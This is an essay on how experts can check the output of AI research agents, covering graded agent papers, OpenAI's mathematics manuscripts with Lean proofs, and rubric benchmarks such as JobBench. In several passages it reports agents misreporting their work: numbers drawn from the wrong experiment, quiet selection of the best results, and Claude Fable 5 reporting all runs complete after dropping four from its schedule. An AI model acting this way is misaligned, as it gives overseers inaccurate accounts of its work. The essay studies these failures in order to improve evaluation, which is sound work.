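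GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its own work was among the papers it judged. To test its verdicts, Lee and colleagues gave each of the original authors three anonymous AI papers and split the authors' comments into separate criticisms. The grader agreed with all 41 of the authors' judgments on whether a paper had achieved the follow-up's goal. On scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered about 75% of the authors' criticisms, and the grader agreed with 64% of those. One author complained that a paper described earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The grader had accepted the same passages because they compared the method with many earlier ones.

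This is reasonable evidence that the grader recognises failures, but it provides little evidence about whether the grader would recognise a good paper, because every submission had failed.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

"Failed on honesty" suggests that agents invented their results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in 18 submissions to Into the Unknown. For each of 256 numbers, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the closest matches in the agent's result files, then decided whether the number came from the experiment the submission described.

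They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or other non-results. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 were missing from the files. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate. In another, the only match for a quantum circuit's cost was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

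The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had already traced. With weights to correct for this, about 81% of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. Searching the agent's files for each number, as someone checking a report might do, accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers.

Two annotators labelled 48 of the numbers independently and agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels following a check against the written rules. Both kappas are far above the roughly 0.25 estimated for GDPval's experts, probably because the question is much narrower. Deciding whether a number came from a particular experiment requires care, but it requires no opinion about style or importance and less specialist knowledge than judging the physics. Both annotators belonged to the research team, so other people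 might agree less often.

The automated checker could do some of this work. It compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files, then tests whether nearby false values would match equally well. It certified about a quarter of the results, and the annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 certified numbers in their sample. But they also traced most of the numbers it did not certify, so an uncertified number is not necessarily wrong, but a person needs to check it.

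Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions for honesty. It passed 12, while the original grader had passed 6. The two agreed on 22, which gives a kappa of about 0.39. Both graders found the fewest problems in the OpenAI agents' work, so GPT-6 Astra's favourable verdicts on its own papers were probably not just favouritism. The count of 114 dishonest submissions is less certain because it depends heavily on which model did the grading.

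Tracing a number to its source does not establish that it is correct. For example, a correlation computed from data that mixed up the mice could still be traced to the agent's own files. A reader who wants to rely on a number needs to know both that it is correct and where it came from, but the Kosmos evaluators tested only whether statements were true, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators tested only where statements came from.

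### Choosing between statements, reports and runs

With 700 expert hours, evaluators could recheck one Kosmos run from start to finish or spend two hours on each of 350 statements, all from different runs. If about 80% of statements are accurate, the 350 checks would let them estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points, but they would learn almost nothing about whether any particular report reached a sound conclusion.

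Statements are the easiest unit to assign to specialists, because a statistician can check a correlation while a neurologist checks a claim about the brain. The verdicts are also specific enough for someone else to dispute. But a sample of statements can't include comparisons or experiments that the agent should have run but didn't. It also gives long reports more influence. Suppose one report contains 100 statements, 90 of them accurate, and another contains 20, of which 8 are accurate. Weighting every statement equally gives an accuracy of 82% (98 of 120), while weighting the two reports equally gives 65%.

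Sampling whole reports helps a user deciding whether to act on a conclusion, because the judge can see when accurate results don't support it, as Nguyen did. But judging a report takes much longer than checking a statement and may require several specialists. A Kosmos run can produce several reports from the same dataset, so evaluators would learn more by judging one report from each of many runs than by judging every report from a few.

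Some problems are visible only in the record of the whole run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study by Epoch AI in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely mentioned the selection. Every number in such a report could be traceable and correct, and the method would still look better than it was. Lee and colleagues found another example in the logs of 64 submissions. Claude Fable 5 had planned a set of experiments, left four off its schedule, and then checked its progress against that same schedule, which showed all 41 runs as complete.

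Checking a log for a few known problems takes much less time than repeating the work, so evaluators can combine the three units. They could draw runs at random, take one report from each, and have an expert judge its main conclusion. The expert would then check the statements that conclusion depends on, search the log for unreported attempts, and check a few other statements chosen at random. Evaluators would need to separately count the statements chosen for their importance, since those wouldn't represent the rest of the report. If all this took ten hours per report, 700 hours would cover 70 reports, enough to estimate the share of reports with a sound main conclusion to within about 12 percentage points.

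## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: more output than experts can read

A mathematical proof usually fails if one step is wrong, because later steps rely on earlier ones, whereas a research report with a few wrong statements can still reach a sound conclusion. Sampling statements, as the Kosmos team did, is therefore a poor way to check a proof. If a proof has 1,000 steps and one is fatally wrong, an expert who checks 100 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Checking a proof requires following the whole argument, and OpenAI published hundreds of new arguments in a single day in October 2026.

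### From 4,000 problems to 719 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 research problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, sorted into 372 "families" of related results. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report relayed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

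International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the main claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and a solution to the free group factor problem, a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2. In Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says anyone who had proved the 7/8 result would have won a Fields Medal.

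OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems. Infobae's later article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), cites Scientific American and credits outside experts. If outsiders found the error within a day, that would be some evidence that readers were finding errors quickly, while an internal audit would not show how closely anyone else had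 read the papers.

*The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (therandomarchivist, 2026) still counted 719 manuscripts in late October. Infobae still reported three withdrawals on 29 November, but added that other papers had needed corrections to errors that invalidated their conclusions. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts on the first day, or 2.4% of the release. This is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody has reported how many of the other 705 an expert has read in full.

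OpenAI announced three more results in late October, all checked by computer, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca*. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, a humorous newsletter by therandomarchivist, lists nine more papers from OpenAI in November and others from Google and Anthropic.

### Why one mathematician can't check another's field

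A proof in a specialised area relies on theorems from earlier papers. To check it, a reader has to know the exact conditions under which each theorem holds and where arguments of that kind tend to go wrong. A complexity theorist may know this for the Unique Games Conjecture but would need long study to judge a proof about operator algebras. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an account of its attempts at ten research problems in February, that correctness in such specialised domains is hard to establish without expert review.

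Even the label "number theory" is too broad for matching manuscripts to experts. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the number theory manuscripts. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's October article. "Relevant" could mean that Buzzard could judge those seven or that they seemed worth reading. If he could judge seven, he could cover about 1% of the release, and reading everything once would take about 100 such experts, each covering different manuscripts.

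Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the prominent results, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This assessment could easily be wrong, because a weaker model may reject a correct proof it can't follow, so Lee would need an expert to check it.

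The writing varies in quality. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Each had seen only some of the papers, so both could be right.

### What a Lean proof settles

Some of the results need much less reading because OpenAI also published their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The writer states a theorem and its proof in full detail, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The program does this regardless of the proof's length or author, and it rejects an argument that fails because of a sign error.

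Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%, had Lean code at release. By late October, the repository put the share at about 42% of principal results, a figure Infobae repeated at the end of November. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about 50% of the results were released without full verification, which would mean about half were fully verified, more than either other figure suggests. The three figures may count different things, but under any of them, a large part of the release still needs human readers to check it.

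A formal proof shows only that the theorem holds as stated in Lean. Experts still have to check that this statement expresses the theorem mathematicians care about. For example, "every prime that is a perfect square is divisible by 100" is true because there are no such primes. A theorem about all objects that meet a definition is true in the same empty way if no object can meet it. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook, since 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

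noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) adds that a reader should check which axioms a proof uses and whether it takes any shortcuts. An extra axiom could simply assume the hard part. Lean can list a proof's axioms automatically, but judging the statement takes someone who knows the field. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, especially since many of the October papers run to more than 100 pages.

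Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, which takes someone who knows the earlier papers. In August OpenAI had released ten results, all with formal proofs, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that group theorists found one of them less novel than it had seemed.

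Lean also cannot show that a result is important or that people can learn anything from the argument. The 32 mathematicians at a Harvard meeting in October recommended formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, with subject experts guiding the shared libraries of definitions and theorems, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). OpenAI used Lean to check its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. Even so, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem only as "apparently" solved and said the proof needed review, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

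### Chosen by the developer, then by the readers

Even if all 719 remaining manuscripts were correct, they would not show how reliable the model is, because OpenAI selected them. According to International Business Times, the company published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI says the model failed to solve thousands of problems, but it has not said which ones.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this is not a reliable success rate, because a family can contain several results, OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it considered minor, and some of the published ones may be wrong. Even a correct success rate would apply only to those 4,000 problems, and it is unclear how they were chosen. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably posed them. OpenAI didn't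 respond to the magazine on this point.

The same gap affected the August release. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had said each of the ten solutions cost less than $2,000 but hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish its October failures as well. Those failures matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the model's next proof, though not to someone who only wants to know whether a particular theorem is true.

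Readers then made a second selection, since the first reactions came mostly from people who recognised a problem from their own field or were drawn to a famous one. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) collects many of these reactions, including one from Isaac Kim, who picked out five results on quantum information and many-body physics. A mistake in a result on a famous problem should surface fairly soon because many people will read it, but a mistake in a paper on a problem that interests a dozen people could remain for years.

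thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find an error and few have appeared. This is fair evidence about the famous results, but much weaker for the rest. If 42% of the families have formal proofs, about 216 don't. Suppose 22 of those contain a serious error and that specialists have read one in ten of the 216 closely. They would have found about two of the 22. A quiet few months would then be compatible with an error in every tenth unformalised family.

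Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs without Lean code. This guess seems reasonable, but checking a random sample would give an estimate of how many results have errors.

### What forty random families could show

The repository lists every family, so it can serve as the sampling frame. Evaluators could divide it by field, draw 40 families in proportion to each field's size, and send each family to specialists in its exact topic. Sampling families is better than sampling manuscripts because errors can spread within a family, as the sign error did to two dependent papers. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that this spread did not surprise him.

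Suppose the specialists find no serious errors in the 40 families. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The true error rate could therefore still be about 7%, or roughly 25 of the 372 families. This upper limit holds even if the errors are concentrated in a few fields, provided the sample is proportional. If specialists catch only four out of five errors, the limit rises to 9%.

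If the sample were divided equally among ten fields, it would include only four families from each, and finding all four correct would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 53% in that field.

Evaluators could learn more from 40 full readings by relying on the Lean proofs where they exist. Experts would check only the formal statements of the formalised families, which is comparatively quick, and do all 40 full readings on a sample of the other 216. If they found no errors, up to about 7% of those 216 could still be wrong, or about 4% of the whole release. This works only if the formal statements are correct. Evaluators also couldn't generalise from one group to the other, because OpenAI may have formalised the proofs that were easiest to formalise.

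Even a sample of 40 families would take 1,600 expert hours to read if one specialist needs a 40-hour week for each. All 372 would take almost 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. A week per family is probably too low an estimate, since a family has about two manuscripts on average and mathematicians often spend months on a major result.

### What the advisory group asked for

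Before the release, OpenAI sought advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians that includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. AGMAI explains on its website that OpenAI had approached some of its members about an external advisory board, and that they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to create an independent group instead. Members are unpaid and have no power over the company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Martin Hairer, one of the nine, adds that they signed nothing limiting what they can say publicly, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

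The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before the release. They start from the norm that mathematicians understand the arguments they publish, have verified them themselves and take responsibility for them, whereas an AI company can publish a proof that nobody there understands.

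Alonso's *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026) summarises the later recommendations, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* compares some of them with what OpenAI did. The table draws on both and on the other reports of the release.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Used an unreleased model and plans to continue testing its most advanced models on mathematics |
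| Name the model | Called it only an internal frontier model |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them |
| Disclose the computing used | Gave an average, but no figure for each problem |
| Provide formal proofs where possible | Provided them for 34% of problems at first |
| Use an independent repository | Used its own on GitHub, and is exploring alternatives that the community would host |
| Fund study of the results through outside non-profits | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, without dates |

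OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. OpenAI couldn't have followed the first recommendation for work it had already done, but its plans for future models directly conflict with that recommendation.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, claims in *Slopocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI completely ignored the recommendations. This is too strong, given the formal proofs and partial disclosures. He more convincingly criticizes the advisory group's members for leaving the mathematical community to assess whether OpenAI had followed their advice, when they were in the best position to do so. The members also stated that their involvement did not validate the results, although Engadget reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs.

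Mathematicians disagree about whether the missing prompts matter. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), written after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Woit argues that companies should describe how they used their agents, as experimental scientists describe their methods. A commenter named Andrew replied that a computer-checkable proof is already more reproducible than most mathematical research, and that nobody asks people to document their inspiration. Andrew is right that a single formalised theorem can be verified without the prompts, but evaluators who want to estimate how well the model works need to know how many attempts it had and how much help people gave it. Sutherland recommends treating claims that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified until outsiders can use the model.

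### Three hours to write, weeks to check

Mathematicians normally check their own proofs first, in their own time, and risk their reputations if a proof is wrong. OpenAI published most of its results before anyone had checked them in Lean, so much of the first checking fell to mathematicians who had not asked for the work. The guide to the release alone is about 40 pages long. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut told The Verge that even reading the list of abstracts was overwhelming.

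The Association for Human Mathematics, which has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, called the release a demonstration of power and objected that human verification began only after so many machine-written papers had appeared. Terence Tao shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Townsend had a more limited objection. He thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have reduced the initial release to about a third of the problems and let experts begin by checking statements instead of whole proofs. It would also have delayed correct results that other mathematicians could already use.

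OpenAI replies that the release is meant to accelerate mathematics. It describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and warns that some results without formal proofs may have problems. It welcomes peer review and promises to withdraw anything it can't fix. It also promises to add more formal proofs and improve the explanations and citations in future releases.

The warning is honest, and the quick withdrawals suggest the company takes corrections seriously. But describing a paper as raw data doesn't make it easier to check. The promised workshops should help people understand the major results but are less likely to get the obscure papers read, because mathematicians will probably attend the workshops on problems they already care about.

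## Agents' Last Exam and JobBench: experts write the criteria before the agent works

The program Lean can check a proof's steps without a mathematician. No such program exists for most professional work, but experts can write tests for a particular task, or a rubric that an AI model applies. They write these once, before any agent attempts the task, and evaluators can then use them to score any number of attempts.

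Writing the criteria in advance can save a lot of expert time. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran 36 combinations of model and agent software on 65 tasks, or 2,340 attempts. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. At that rate, experts would need about 4,250 hours to grade every JobBench attempt once. JobBench's automated grader costs about $2 per combination, or roughly $70 for all 36.

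### From a finished project to a grading program

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, relies mainly on tests written in code. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) describes 1,490 tasks across 55 fields of computer-based work, and credits more than 250 industry experts in one place and more than 300 in another. Most contributors list a university affiliation, although some work at banks, hospitals or software companies. The contributor list doesn't give their years of experience, so they are hard to compare with GDPval's graders, who each had at least four years in the occupation.

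An expert submits a project they have already completed, often over days or weeks. The submission includes a description, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way to evaluate it. Reviewers accept it or ask for revisions, as at an academic conference. Engineers then set up a virtual computer with the right software, write the grading program and do a trial run. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct and that the program is neither too strict nor too lenient. When the paper came out, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for quality control.

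Most grading programs apply a pass/fail test before they measure quality. For example, if an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine, the program can first check whether the cutter would collide with anything. If it would, the agent scores zero. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished surface matches the expert's version. One program grades 18 different workpieces, so the expert's work applies to more than one task.

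This rule prevents unusable work from getting a high average score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 coding tasks, has a similar rule. Its graders give partial credit, but they cap the score when something essential is missing and give zero to any change that should never go into the software.

Code alone can't grade a minority of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, such as those that produce video clips. For these, an AI model answers narrow yes/no questions and a program adds up the answers. Snorkel AI, which funds and contributes to the benchmark, therefore overstates the role of code in *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026) when it presents all the grading as code.

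### What the latest scores cover

In the June paper, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks but none of the 38 hardest. By late November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% of the tasks passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 42.6%. Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks, so Gemini passed only four more than Astra.

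Some of the increase since June may come from the change in the task set. Another Snorkel AI listing, apparently for the older set, gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 34.2%, which matches 52 passes out of 152 tasks. Its score of 42.6% on the newer set matches 52 out of 122. If Astra passed the same 52 tasks both times, its score rose about eight points without any improvement in its work.

The 122 tasks include 19 each in business, computing and health, but only two in law and one in social science. No task had a known probability of selection, because the collection depended on which experts offered projects and which projects the organisers commissioned. Contributors can earn co-authorship and cash awards, which helps with recruitment but may attract academics more than, say, practising accountants.

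### Scoring a reporter's work in JobBench

JobBench has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, with an average of 35.6 yes/no criteria per task. The tasks come from duties that workers said they would like AI to take over in a survey of more than 1,500 Americans. They are therefore weighted by workers' preferences rather than by use, employment, value or harm. A good score means that an agent can do work people want to hand over, which may be a small part of their job.

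Li and colleagues recruited experts through Prolific, a site for research participants, and Upwork. The experts sketched the tasks, and AI tools helped expand the sketches into files, instructions and criteria. Related criteria form a group worth a fixed number of points, and an agent earns those points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If group r is worth w points, and z is 1 when the agent meets all its criteria and 0 otherwise, then

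score = Σ wᵣzᵣ / Σ wᵣ

In one task, the agent must prepare a newspaper story about lead in Connecticut's drinking water and its effects on children. The agent has to write a two-page pitch to the editor, analyse the data in a workbook and keep a log of its sources. The table shows the task's eight groups of criteria applied to an invented attempt.

| What the group checks | Points available | Points earned | Reason for losing points |
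|---|---|---|---|
| Five cities' places on the state's high-risk list | 8 | 8 | |
| Change in lead levels from 2020 to 2024 | 8 | 8 | |
| Connecticut's blood tests against national figures | 10 | 0 | Doesn't explain that the high 2017 rate comes from only 1,666 children |
| Blood test results for each city | 6 | 6 | |
| A log with at least 15 sourced entries | 8 | 8 | |
| The law that lowered the state's blood lead threshold | 6 | 6 | |
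| Lead pipes and the plan to replace them | 8 | 0 | Counts the pipes but omits the ten-year deadline |
| Water readings above the old and new limits | 6 | 6 | |
| **Total** | **60** | **42** | |

The attempt met 24 of the 26 listed criteria (92%) but scored 42/60, or 70%. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that an agent gets no credit if it finds the right fact but draws the wrong conclusion from it. However, an agent can lose as many points for one omission as for not attempting that part of the task.

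The highest score on the 65 main tasks was 45.9%, from Claude Opus 4.7. An inexpensive model, Grok 4.1 Fast, did the grading. To check it, Li and colleagues compared its scores with those given by Claude Opus 4.5 and found that they differed by at most 0.7 points. This supports using the cheaper grader, but it can't show whether experts would agree with either model. The two models could also produce similar averages while disagreeing about many individual criteria.

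### Standards that apply to new outputs

The criteria in Agents' Last Exam and JobBench fit only the tasks they were written for, so they can't be used to grade a random sample of real agent outputs, where nearly every request is new. Forum AI, an organisation that builds evaluations, has tried to develop standards general enough to grade outputs its experts have never seen.

Its October 2026 paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describes several hundred hours of interviews with senior practitioners in several domains. The interviewers showed them AI answers and asked what had influenced their judgment and what would have changed it. A small internal team turned the recurring reasoning into written standards. Other experts then applied the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Engineers used the resulting labels to build and adjust an automated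 grader.

So far, the paper has tested this only on news. One standard sorts each source an AI cites into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and another flags outlets under state control. Under a third, experts label whether an answer is politically neutral given the request and, if it isn't, which way it leans. An answer that argues for one side can count as neutral if the user asked for that argument.

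| Judgment | Items in the test, approximately | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Automated grader's match with the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 150 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 150 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 160 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 100 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

For each label, F1 combines how often the grader is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Unlike alpha, F1 doesn't correct for chance, so the 0.97 for state-controlled outlets doesn't mean that the grader is more reliable than the experts.

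Forum AI aimed for agreement between experts with an alpha of at least 0.67. Agreement on political lean fell just short. Agreement on state control met the target, but its 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.83 because few outlets in the test were state-controlled. Agreement was clearly high on the type of source, as it was on the similarly narrow task of tracing numbers to their experiments.

The grader did worse on whole answers, where its scores for source quality had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. If evaluators combined those scores with a small expert-graded sample, using the correction described earlier, they would need roughly 14% fewer expert grades.

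The paper also compares its grader with AI models that wrote their own standards. The expert-guided grader identified bad sources with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. But Forum AI's experts defined "bad", and Codex and Claude Code were given neither the definitions nor any labels. The result therefore shows that a grader needs to be given the standard it should apply, but not that finding the standard required hundreds of hours of interviews.

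All five authors list an affiliation with Forum AI, which has an interest in the method working. The tests also leave out factual accuracy, which the paper treats as a harder problem for later work, so an answer could cite reputable newspapers and treat both parties fairly but still be wrong.

### The parts of a task that earn no points

Criteria can also miss the most important part of a task. JobBench's description of the newspaper story lists seven reasoning challenges, and four of them earn no points of their own. The most serious of these four is whether water is to blame. When state officials investigated the homes of affected children, they did not identify water as a lead hazard in any of them, and the editor worried that the real cause was paint. An agent could ignore this problem and still score 60 out of 60. Six of those points depend on naming the state law that lowered the threshold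 for lead in blood, which does not appear in the main instructions.

Li and colleagues require every criterion to be objective and to have a clear yes/no answer. Such a criterion is much easier to write for the name of a law than for whether a story handles conflicting evidence fairly, though an experienced editor would probably notice unfair handling on a first reading.

More criteria help only if they cover different things. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, describes another benchmark, MKA, with 14,284 expert-weighted criteria for 200 tasks. That is about 71 per task, twice as many as JobBench has. But if all 71 only check names and figures, they could still miss an account that gives the wrong cause.

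Whole tasks are excluded for the same reason. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objectively checkable target. They suggest asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. That tests whether an agent can build a game but not whether it can design one worth playing. In law, Snorkel AI's published example asks the agent to calculate fees from a billing register. A perfect score would be little evidence of how well the agent advises clients.

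Wang and colleagues thought benchmarks favoured computing because computing work is easy to verify. Agents' Last Exam covers far more fields, but it still selects the easily verified work in each field.

After the JobBench criteria are written, several agents attempt each task many times. Li and colleagues keep a task only if the attempts together pass more than 90% of its groups of criteria. This removes tasks with criteria that are impossible to meet, but it can also remove tasks with sound criteria that current agents can't meet. JobBench may therefore leave out some of the work on which agents are weakest.

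### When the experts' answers are wrong

Some of the criteria that survive are faulty. In the newspaper task, the agent must identify water readings above the federal limit of 15 parts per billion. One criterion correctly lists Waterbury's two readings from 2023. Another requires the workbook to reflect a data column that also marks Hartford's 2024 readings as over the limit, although they were 11.8 and 10.4. An agent that corrected this error, which the people who set the task missed, could lose all six points for that group, which would lower the score in the worked example from 70% to 60%.

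A data-entry task has a different fault. It requires different labels for the same kind of error. The agent must classify 108.00 typed for 180.00 as a "transposition" (swapped digits), but 5.05 typed for 5.50, which also swaps two digits, as a "typo". An agent that used the same label for both would lose 10 of the task's 92 points.

These criteria had been through an automated audit, a review by annotators and the trial with agents. The trial was unlikely to catch them, because a group counts as achievable if one attempt passes it, and across many attempts some agent will probably copy the incorrect column or happen to choose "typo".

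Larger audits have found many more faults in other benchmarks written or checked by experts. The figures come from Epoch AI's pages *SWE-bench Verified* and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, both from 2026, and from the study of Humanity's Last Exam described earlier.

| Benchmark | What the audit covers | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them | Tests reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the 138 |
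| FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems | All problems | Errors in 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicts about 29% of the official answers |

OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks it examined (59%), which is 16% of the full 500. The true share for the benchmark is probably higher than 16%, since some of the other 362 tasks may also have faults. But it is unlikely to be anywhere near 59%, because the audit covered tasks that models often fail, and models often fail tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. The result for Humanity's Last Exam covers only two subjects, so it doesn't show how many of the mathematics answers are wrong. Only Epoch's June figure for FrontierMath describes a whole benchmark.

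Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks reject correct work and an agent fails half of all the tasks, the faulty ones account for at most a tenth of its failures. If the agent fails only 10% of the tasks, the faulty ones could account for half of its failures.

### Criteria that other people can correct

Auditors could find these faults because somebody had written down the tests and answers. Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath. Anyone can likewise read JobBench's criterion about Hartford, see that 11.8 is less than 15, remove the criterion and rescore the saved attempts. If a panel had given the newspaper story 60% without recording its reasons, nobody could tell whether a judge had misread the limit, and the only remedy would be to ask new experts to read the work.

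This is a strong argument for writing things down, but a panel can do that too. GDPval's graders had to explain their rankings, so one accountant could find a mistake in another's explanation. A panel can't, however, apply the correction to every earlier output at almost no cost, as evaluators can with an automated grader.

Much of the written material is also secret. Sun and colleagues released about 10% of their tasks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* released 24 of its 100, and Forum AI publishes its standards but not its test questions. They have good reason, since developers could train their models on published answers, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting the criteria. A benchmark's owner could let independent experts inspect a random sample confidentially. If they checked 100 criteria and found no faults, the share of faulty criteria in the whole benchmark would probably be below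 3%.

Writing criteria in advance is more worthwhile the more often evaluators reuse them. Suppose experts need 20 hours to write and review the criteria for one task, and two hours to judge one finished output. The criteria start to save time after ten outputs. A benchmark that tests dozens of agents will easily exceed that number, but a customer's request for advice on a particular lease may produce only one output.

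Judging afterwards also lets experts respond to what the agent did. An editor who read the story on lead could object that it ignored paint, even if no criterion mentioned paint. Evaluators could then add that criterion and rescore the earlier attempts, so the expert's reading would also improve the automated grades. To find such gaps, experts would need to read some outputs that had already earned full marks.

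## Partitioned supervision: one answer that crosses several specialists' fields

Whether experts write criteria in advance or grade finished work, they have to know what a good answer looks like. Some questions cross so many fields that nobody does. For example, a patient's symptoms might come from the heart, the lungs, the gut or the nervous system. A cardiologist who can't name the disease may still be sure that the heart isn't the cause. Yin and colleagues propose using such partial judgments to measure an AI system's accuracy, an approach they call partitioned human supervision.

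The cardiologist's "not the heart" is a complementary label, which marks one answer as wrong without identifying the right one. Below, "exclusion" means the same thing, and a "full label" identifies the right answer.

### One yes/no question per case

The method needs multiple-choice questions with K options, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, evaluators pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that field. A "yes" gives a full label, because only one option is right, while a "no" rules out that option.

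With four options, the random pick is the right field a quarter of the time, so 400 questions produce about 100 full labels and 300 exclusions. This chance is the same for easy and hard questions, so questions with full labels should be about as hard as those with exclusions.

The AI answers the same questions. On those with an exclusion, evaluators measure q, the share of its answers that avoid the excluded option. This share is higher than the AI's accuracy because a wrong answer can also avoid the excluded option by luck.

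The size of that luck is easy to work out. A right answer always avoids the excluded option. A wrong answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the excluded option is equally likely to be any of them, so a wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If A is the AI's accuracy, then on average

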